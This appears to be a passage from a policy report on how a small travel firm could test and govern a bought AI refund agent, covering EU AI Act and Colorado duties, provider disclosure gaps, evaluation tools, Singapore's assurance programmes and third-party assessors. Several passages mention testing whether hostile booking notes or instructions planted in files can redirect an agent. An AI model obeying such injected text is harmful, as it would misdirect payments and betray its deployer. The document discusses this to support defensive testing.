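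Some deployers must also write a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. It describes whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that deliver public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The travel firm is none of these. Deployers can draw on the provider's information for the assessment, so it doesn't require them to test the system either.

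### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The same applies if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, which a small firm could easily do by accident. If the travel firm's owner gives a general office assistant a stack of CVs and asks it to rank them, the firm may become the provider of a hiring system.

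The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A firm that ignored such a statement would have to do all the testing and documentation without a right to the information it needs.

Being the provider matters less for the refund agent, because changing its instructions doesn't make it high-risk. But the provider of any AI system that deals directly with people must ensure those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. A travel firm that built its own refund agent therefore has this duty.

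### What changed in 2026, and what small firms are spared

The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The law firm Cobalt says the transparency duties kept their original date of 2 August. The later dates below come from AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

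| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August, and new bans on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
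| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I |

The travel firm's hiring agent therefore has another year before the duties in the first table apply to it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made these changes. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also softens a duty on every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. They no longer have to *ensure* that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

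Small and medium-sized firms get simpler documentation, and the amendments extend this relief to somewhat larger ones. Steptoe, another law firm, gives the new limits as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet under a separate limit. For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A firm with a turnover of €3 million could therefore be fined at most €90,000.

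Simpler documentation helps small firms that make AI systems but does little for those that buy them, because the deployer's duties in the first table are the same for a twelve-person firm as for a bank.

### Outside the high-risk list

Most agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories. The 30 products in the AI Agent Index, a survey of widely used agents, are advertised mainly for research, automating business processes and operating websites. None of these uses is high-risk in itself, but automating a business process can be if the process involves hiring.

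Other law applies regardless. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, because its website chatbot had told him he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a travel firm whose agent promises a customer €240 should not expect to avoid liability by blaming the software.

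The firm is also still bound by its contract with the customer and the rules of its trade. If it sells package holidays in the EU, for example, it has 14 days to refund a customer who cancels, whether a person or an AI agent handles the request.

If the software company processes customers' data on the firm's behalf, data protection law requires it to let the firm audit how it handles that data. This right doesn't cover how often the agent gets refunds wrong.

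### Colorado's law, which has no size threshold

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI might delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected it to start on time.

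The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The developer must tell each deployer the system's purpose, the kinds of data it was trained on, its known limitations and how to monitor it. The developer must also give notice of any update likely to affect the results, including changes to the model or the default settings.

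The deployer has to tell people that it uses such a system and keep records for three years. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days what role the system played and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have the authority to change the decision, and not default to the system's output.

These duties apply to organisations of any size. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the earlier law had an exception for small deployers and the new one does not. California's rules, which start on the same day, exempt any business that stays below all three of these thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal data on 100,000 consumers or households, and half of revenue from selling or sharing such data. A travel firm with a dozen staff would probably be exempt in California, but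 it would have to comply in Colorado if it used an agent to rank applicants there.

The refund agent is outside the Colorado law because travel is not one of the listed areas. Even for the systems it covers, the law doesn't require testing. Developers must disclose the limitations they know about, so a developer that has done little testing will have few to disclose.

Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature has budgeted for less than half of one full-time post in the first year. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complains that businesses can't rely on such a statement.

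### What providers disclose

A buyer that isn't going to test an agent thoroughly needs to know how well the provider has tested it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this information on 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the latest edition of the index. They recorded 45 facts about each agent, as of 31 December 2025, from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the developers.

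No internal safety results were found for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing was found for 23. Only four had a published safety report that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. Nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks, so buyers could learn about an agent's abilities more easily than about its failures.

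The gaps were largest for the products a small firm is most likely to buy. The index has eight safety entries for each agent. Among the 13 business-process agents, 66% of these entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

Someone may have tested an agent even if its entry is empty. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves, and a provider may share results with customers who ask. Only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments on their entries. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, so a refund agent from a small software company wouldn't appear in it. Such a company might publish even less, but its staff might be easier to reach by phone.

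One of the index's case studies shows why even a cooperative provider can't supply everything. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business create an agent by filling in templates, and the platform chooses the model automatically. HubSpot reports that an outside company tried to break into the system, but the index found no published method or results. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use their agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that the finished agent is a joint product, and that neither side can fully see what the other contributed.

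### What a deployer can do without the provider

The methods described in earlier sections assume access that a buyer may not have. The travel firm can partly make up for this with its own systems:

| What the provider may not supply | Why the firm needs it | What the firm can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | To see whether the agent checked who was asking | Record every request that reaches its booking and payment systems |
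| Model version and notice of changes | To know whether old test results still apply | Run the same tasks every night and watch for a drop |
| Permission to attack the agent | To find out whether a hostile booking note can redirect a refund | Test the limits in its own payment system |
| A test version of the agent | To run trials without touching real bookings | Create invented bookings in the live system, with small sums and its own cards |
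| Results from other customers | To detect failures too rare to appear in its own cases | Very little |

The missing logs also weaken the AI Act's requirement that deployers of high-risk systems keep the logs under their control, because a deployer that receives no logs cannot keep them. In the index, ten of the 30 agents showed users a detailed record of the agent's actions. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified customers when they reached a usage limit.

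Testing an agent by attacking it without permission may breach the provider's terms, and could affect other customers if the service is shared. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a programme for reporting security flaws. These programmes can give outsiders permission to look for flaws, but the provider decides what they cover, and that may not include trying to redirect one firm's refunds.

Making fake bookings in the live system is the riskiest of these workarounds. A hotel may hold a real room for a guest who doesn't exist, and a failed trial could alter a real customer's booking. It's better to pay for a test version, if the provider sells one.

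### A question the owner can't answer alone

Suppose the firm bought its refund agent and runs the nightly test described earlier. The agent usually passes 19 of the 20 tasks. On 10 November it passes 14, and it does no better on the following nights. The firm hasn't changed its policy or its booking system, so the owner wants to know whether the software company has changed the agent.

The refund employee reads the agent's emails and finds that the new failures all involve customers who cancel exactly seven days before arrival. These customers are entitled to a refund, but the agent now refuses it. The firm can therefore send such cases to a person and search its records for customers who were wrongly refused.

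The firm can't tell whether the company switched to another model, edited the hidden instructions or shortened the policy text to save tokens. How much of the firm's earlier testing is still valid depends on which of these changed. The old results on identity checks and hostile notes probably still hold if the company only changed one sentence about dates, but the firm has to repeat those tests if the company replaced the model.

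The software company could look this up in minutes, but it has no reason to. Its monitoring shows the agent answering promptly and calling its tools correctly. Refusals are normal under a refund policy, and nobody at the company has read this one. The company and the deployer have to talk to find the cause, because the company has the list of changes and the deployer knows which refunds are wrong.

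If the agent decided insurance claims in Colorado, the software company would have to give notice of an update like this. For hotel refunds, the firm can rely only on its contract. It could ask for the model version in every log, two weeks' notice of changes and the option to keep the old version for a month. But a software company with hundreds of customers has little reason to negotiate special terms with one that pays a few thousand euros a year. The firm has more influence before it signs, when it can still choose a software company that offers these terms to everyone.

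### The same test costs a small firm more

The number of trials needed to rule out a given failure rate doesn't depend on the size of the firm. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, the travel firm would need about 3,000 refunds without a failure. Collecting them would take 18 months, and the agent would probably have changed by then. A provider with 500 customers of that size would see as many refunds in about a day, but it could count the failures only if its customers reported them.

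Evaluation doesn't cost less for smaller firms either. The $11,840 budget in the previous section comes to almost $1,000 per employee in a firm of twelve and about $10 in a firm of 1,200.

Very little evidence exists on what small firms spend. A recital in the EU's regulation mentions data showing that strict training duties burden smaller firms in particular, but gives no figure. Crenshaw objects that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of its law's costs. The objection is fair, even though the Chamber lobbies for lighter rules, because without an estimate nobody can tell whether a firm of twelve people could afford to comply.

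There is even less evidence about agents. The survey of start-ups described earlier covered companies that make AI products, and VentureBeat's survey excluded companies with fewer than 100 employees. Neither measured how a small firm assesses an agent it has bought, so the calculations here show why the burden is probably heavy, but not its size.

### Who should bear the duty?

One position is that duties should fall on whoever has the most knowledge and resources, which is usually the provider. The provider can read the logs, controls changes to the agent, and can spread the cost of testing over all its customers. If 500 firms buy the same agent and each spends 40 hours attacking it, they will spend 20,000 hours and mostly find the same weaknesses. The provider could fix those weaknesses for everyone, whereas a deployer that finds one can usually only report it. Staufer and colleagues lean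 towards this position on disclosure. They observe that companies selling tools to build agents often leave safety to the user, and they suggest that voluntary reporting has failed and that governments may need to require reporting.

The opposing argument is that only the deployer knows the setting and which errors it can tolerate. The software company can't specify the correct answer for a cancellation at 11 p.m. seven days before arrival, because the answer depends on the travel firm's policy. It also doesn't know whether the firm would rather overpay ten customers by €5 each or wrongly refuse one. The deployer also controls the agent's permissions. If the provider had to pay for every loss, the travel firm would have little reason to keep its €200 limit and might raise it to €2,000 to save staff time.

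Both arguments have gaps. The provider may have fewer resources than the deployer, as when a start-up with five staff and no testers sells a refund agent to an airline. The deployer also shouldn't decide alone which errors are tolerable when those errors harm other people. A travel firm may accept refusing one in 50 valid refund claims, but the customers it refuses would not, which is a reason for consumer law to set a minimum standard that neither the provider nor the deployer can waive.

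Most of the dispute disappears if each duty goes to the party better able to carry it out. The provider is better placed to test what is the same for every customer, such as resistance to hostile text, and to announce changes. The deployer is better placed to define the correct answers, set the limits and decide what result is good enough. The AI Act divides the work roughly this way for high-risk systems, but it doesn't require deployers to test the agent on their own cases. A firm could therefore use a well-documented agent exactly as instructed and still not know that the agent misreads the firm's refund policy.

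In discrimination cases, Colorado's law divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. It also voids contract terms that would shift liability for one company's own discriminatory acts to the other, so a small deployer can't take on the developer's share by signing a standard contract. But the deployer may still have to show that the fault lay in the model or the scaffold, which requires logs that perhaps only the developer has.

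## Outside help: shared tools, public test programmes and third-party assessors

The travel firm can't force the software company to hand over its logs, but it can get help with much of the remaining work from free software, public programmes and specialist firms that test for a fee. A firm of twelve people needs to know whether it can use this help, what it would pay, and how much work its own staff would still have to do.

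### Free software

Inspect, an open-source evaluation harness that the UK's AISI released in 2024, handles much of the routine work of running trials. A developer supplies the tasks, the agent and the grader. Inspect can then start each trial in a fresh container, repeat it as often as needed, and save a log that people can read step by step. The firm's developer would still have to build the copy of the booking database and write the code that compares its final state with the correct one.

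The harness behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is also free. Princeton University's *HAL* site now reports 26,597 trials and offers their logs in encrypted form, so that scrapers can't collect the answers for a future model's training data. The harness records its logs through Weave, another company's product, so the travel firm should find out where the logs are stored before it uses real customers' messages.

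A firm can try Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses a model to search logs for behaviour the user describes in ordinary language. It saves reading time, but somebody still has to check a sample of its labels by hand.

NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes open-source software that checks an agent's factual claims against documents chosen by people. A model judges whether the source supports the claim, whether the agent has left out part of the source's message, and whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim. Suppose the refund agent writes that the policy entitles a customer to 80% of the price, but omits the next sentence, which says that payment takes a week. The first check would pass and the second should fail. None of the checks would detect a payment to the wrong card, because they cover only what the agent wrote.

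All these tools require that a program can start the agent and read its output. If the firm bought an agent that works only inside the vendor's website, a free harness is of little use until the vendor provides a way to connect it to the agent.

### Pooling results

Pooling test results could help firms find failures that are too rare for one firm to detect. Suppose six travel firms use the same refund agent, and each runs it on 100 different tasks without a failure. Each firm alone can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Their combined 600 tasks lower that limit to 0.5%. Pooling works only if all six firms use the same version of the agent, and it can't rule out a fault that only one firm's refund policy triggers.

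Testers also need to record their results in the same way. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval coalition, offers a common format for evaluation results from different sources. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI host the coalition. A common format saves others from deciphering each tester's files, but it can't make two results comparable if the testers used different scaffolds or graders. It also can't help if firms keep their results private, as most do.

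### Singapore tests 17 real applications

The most informative public programme for deployers began in Singapore in February 2025. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had AI applications. About half of the 33 were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places.

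AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the pilot's rules. Each application had to use at least one language model or a model that also handles images or sound, and had to be in use or intended for use. The tester had to be independent of the organisations that built and deployed the application, and had to run technical tests on the whole application rather than only check the paperwork or test the model alone.

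Nine applications were fully in use, seven were open to a limited group and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and twelve had a person check the output as part of the process. Only three used a model to direct an agent's work, so most of the evidence is about simpler systems that summarise documents or answer questions.

Ten of the pairs simulated unusual cases, nine used test data specific to the application, seven attacked it deliberately and five used standard benchmarks. Most used both model judges and human reviewers. They reported these difficulties:

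| Difficulty | Applications out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or creating suitable test data | 13 |
| Limited or slow access to the application | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security rules | 5 |
| No detailed record of the steps inside the application | 4 |
| Getting time from experts in the subject | 4 |
| Results that changed when repeated | 3 |

A few pairs needed hundreds of hours, but many needed 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks. Those 50 to 100 hours are less than the 173 hours of labour in the travel firm's budget, but the pairs spent so much time deciding what to test that they had little left for running the tests. Most used only a few hundred test cases.

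Changi General Hospital's application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends when a patient should have another examination. The usual test would compare its final answer with an expert's. The testing firm Softserve added two checks in ordinary code. One compared the extracted facts with the expert's list, and the other worked out which recommendation followed from those facts under the medical guideline. If the final answer is wrong, the hospital can see whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline. AI Verify Foundation warns that a general score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, although a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could make the rest of the summary worthless.

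The organisers did not ask to see the test results, which probably made it easier for banks and hospitals to take part. But it also means the pilot can't show how many applications failed or whether outside testing improved them. The pilot does show what slows testers down, above all a shortage of test data.

### Programmes a small firm could join

The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. By May 2026 it had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation, and the latest group included a hiring agent and an accounting product that uses agents.

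AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* favours unusual applications, because each one has to add to what the organisers already know. A refund agent might qualify as an example of an agent in the travel industry, but probably not if the programme already included many refund agents. The programme introduces the firm to a tester and gives guidance, but it doesn't supply a test environment or certify the result. The tester may charge a fee, and the organisers were working towards paying part of it, with preference for testing done in Singapore. Participants keep their results private but have to publish some details of the method.

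Firms elsewhere can still follow Singapore's guidance. On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, developed with government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI. *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026) lists the kit's four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers which tools and information an agent used and whether it respected its permissions, as well as the final result. The travel firm can use the kit as a reminder to test for a refund to the wrong card, but it still has to decide which refunds are correct.

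The EU's AI Act provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which national authorities supervise companies while they develop and test AI systems. The main benefit is advice about the law from the authority that enforces it. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. The sandboxes are mainly for providers, although a provider can apply together with a deployer. A travel firm that bought its AI agent from a software company would therefore need that company to take part.

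A firm that only wants to know which rules apply can use Small Business Standards' *SME Assessment Tool for AI Requirements*. The firm answers questions about its system's purpose, and the tool sorts the system into one of the Act's risk levels without testing whether the system works.

### What the safety institutes learned from testing agents together

Government institutes from several countries have also tested agents together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The aim was to improve testing methods, so the paper identifies the models only by letter, and buyers can't use the results to choose between products.

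The fraud and leakage part had 158 tasks. The institutes used English and eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Korean. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and people then checked the judges' verdicts.

Much of the work went into making usable tasks. Few public tests for agents existed, so the institutes turned questions written for chat models into instructions, for example by changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". In some existing tests, a language model simulated the tools, so the same call could return different results. The institutes replaced the model with hand-written simulated tools so that every agent would face the same conditions. Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because the testers had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in the local language.

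They also had to decide what counts as safe. An agent passes by refusing a request to commit fraud. But if the user asks for something harmless and a file contains a hostile instruction, the agent should ignore the instruction and carry on, so it fails if it refuses the whole job. A third group of tasks left out important information, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a message, and the agent could pass by asking for it. The travel firm could use all three types in its own tests.

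The people checking the model judges' verdicts could see what the judges had decided, which may have made them more likely to agree. The measured rate of disagreement could therefore understate how often the judges were wrong. Hiding the judges' verdicts from the checkers, as Dubois and colleagues recommend, would avoid this.

The institutes of South Korea and Singapore have also tested whether agents can do customer-service and office work without leaking data. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes this testing, which is closer to the refund agent's work than most public tests.

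Taking part in a shared test doesn't necessarily give an institute the ability to run one. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined three joint exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling results to writing new fraud tasks and tools, but the published records don't show it running a model. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or model access behind it were at most partly independent.

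The travel firm could likewise lose the ability to repeat its test if its staff write 100 tasks inside a testing company's private platform and the contract ends. It should insist on keeping the tasks, the correct answers and the logs in a form that other software can read.

### What a third-party assessor does

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, divides outside assessments into three types. An assessor can confirm the developer's own tests, challenge its conclusions with different tests, or supplement its staff with skills they lack. The Forum wrote about dangerous abilities in new models, but the division also works for a refund agent:

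| Purpose | What the assessor might do | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Rerun the software company's tests and check its grading | The same version of the agent, the tasks and the grading rules | Anything the original tests left out |
| Challenge | Write new hostile booking notes | A test version and permission to attack it | Attacks the assessor didn't think of |
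| Supplement | Write and run tasks based on the travel firm's policy | The policy, past requests and time with the refund employee | Misunderstandings that the assessor shares with the firm |

An assessor can sometimes check a result without running the agent. For example, they might notice from the test design that every arrival date is later than the 12th of the month, so no task could reveal whether the agent confuses days and months. But reading the design won't reveal a bug in the code that ran the test.

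Assessors can attack a system more effectively when they know how it works inside. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Advai attacked a fact-checking application that works in several steps, and improved its attacks once it knew what each step passed to the next. A firm that bought its agent often can't give an assessor this kind of access.

Assessors who depend on repeat business from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable results, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* A deployer who pays for a test usually wants to hear about failures, but may be unable to get the access the test needs. If the software company's 500 customers each paid €20, they could commission a €10,000 test, and the company would not control the assessor's fee. Somebody, perhaps a trade association, would have to organise this, and customers who paid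 nothing would benefit too. If the software company pays instead, it should agree before the test starts that customers will see the whole report, including the failures.

### Finding a competent assessor

Qualified assessors are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess advanced models, and Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit group, says the necessary mix of skills is often hard to find. Singapore accredited its first five testing firms in October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, Resaro, Vulcan and the local branch of PwC.

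According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, applicants pay no fee but must show technical skill, sound finances and a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only specific kinds of test. The programme's example of a technical standard is IMDA's earlier kit for applications based on language models, so a buyer should ask whether a firm's accreditation covers agents. The buyer also remains responsible for risks the tests didn't cover, including those from later updates.

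Specialists' calculations are also worth checking. In the Singapore pilot's report, a co-founder of one testing firm writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and raising that chance to 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

Published prices would help small firms, but Singapore's programme lets testers set their own fees. At the $60 an hour used in the earlier budget, the pilot's typical 50 to 100 hours would cost $3,000 to $6,000, including the deployer's own time, though specialists probably charge more per hour. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, one of the pilot's testers, complained that the cost and complexity of testing were a particular burden for organisations without deep expertise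 or large security budgets.

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the large developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The travel firm may learn something from these audits about the company that trained its agent's model, but the auditors won't examine the agent's tools or the firm's refund policy.

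### Certificates and insurance

A certificate can confirm that a company follows good procedures without showing that its agent works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation handles risks. BSI (2025), a British certification company, announced in November 2025 that it was the first body the UK's national accreditation service had accredited to certify companies against the standard.

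MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, notes that the standard contains no measurements to show whether a model's risks are acceptable. It is right, so a software company could hold the certificate and still sell an agent that pays 5% of refunds wrongly. MLCommons does benefit from pointing out this gap, because it offers to fill it with its own private tests.

A standard for the tests themselves is at an early stage. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes a proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks and deliberate attacks. Participants in the pilot had asked for standards that would let two testers get the same result on the same system. Such a standard would make assessors' reports easier to compare, but the travel firm would still have to tell assessors what the correct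 refunds are.

Insurance covers some of the damage an agent causes but does not improve the agent. If the agent gets 2% of the firm's 2,000 annual refunds wrong, at an average cost of €30 each, the firm can expect to lose €1,200 a year. Insuring this loss makes little sense, because the insurer would have to charge at least €1,200 plus its own costs. Insurance can make more sense for a rare, large loss. For example, if an attacker reached the €2,000 daily limit for ten days before anyone noticed, the firm would lose €20,000.

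An insurer can't price that cover fairly without knowing how often such attacks succeed, and too few companies publish the necessary figures. It may therefore charge a high premium, exclude certain losses or require tests before it offers cover. The travel firm should first ask whether its existing policy covers wrong payments made by software. Insurance also pays the firm, so it doesn't by itself help a customer whose valid refund the agent refused.

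### Who should do which part

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways of assigning the development of tests for advanced models:

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, access to secret information | High cost, little support for other testers |
| An institute with hired experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight | High cost, time spent on coordination |
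| Academics or other third parties, with grants | Freedom to experiment, replication by several groups | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
| An AI company | Expertise, lower cost | Conflict of interest |

They propose first finding out who is capable of developing a test and then choosing the most suitable candidate. Their criteria include the expertise required, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the test, the developer's incentives, access to the model and cost.

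The criteria often conflict. The software company has the best access to its refund agent and could test it most cheaply, but it also has the strongest reason to want a good score. Splitting the work can reduce this problem. An outside assessor could write the attacks, keep them secret until the day of the test, and then watch the software company run them on its own computers. The company wouldn't have to hand over its code, and it couldn't prepare the agent for those particular attacks.

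The travel firm is best placed to handle the refund tasks because only it knows its policy. Academics are better placed to look for flaws in widely used tests, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues did, because they can publish what they find. Public institutes can develop methods that no single company would pay for, such as tests in languages with few speakers online. Neither group will do the travel firm's work for it, but their tools and methods can make its own tests cheaper.

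### Do shared tests save work where it matters?

Critics of shared tests can point to SWE-bench Verified, where models had seen some of the answers in training, and to the Singapore pilot, where only five of the 17 pairs used standard benchmarks. Testers used them to check for general risks such as offensive content, not whether an application answered correctly from its owner's documents.

Leaked answers are much more of a problem for shared tasks than for shared tools, because a model can't learn the right refund from Inspect's code. Tasks can also be partly public. Travel firms could share a template in which a customer cancels a certain number of days before arrival, while each firm keeps its own prices, dates and policy private. A software company could still train its agent on the template, but if the agent then handled unfamiliar prices and policies correctly, it would have learned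 something useful.

Supporters reply that shared tests leave more scarce effort for local ones. If a free harness halved the 40 hours the travel firm budgeted for its test environment, the firm would save $1,200, about a tenth of the total. But those 20 hours would be the developer's, and the refund employee's time is scarcer. The developer could use those hours to make the copy of the booking system more realistic or to turn past requests into draft tasks. With drafts, the employee would check each task instead of writing it from scratch.
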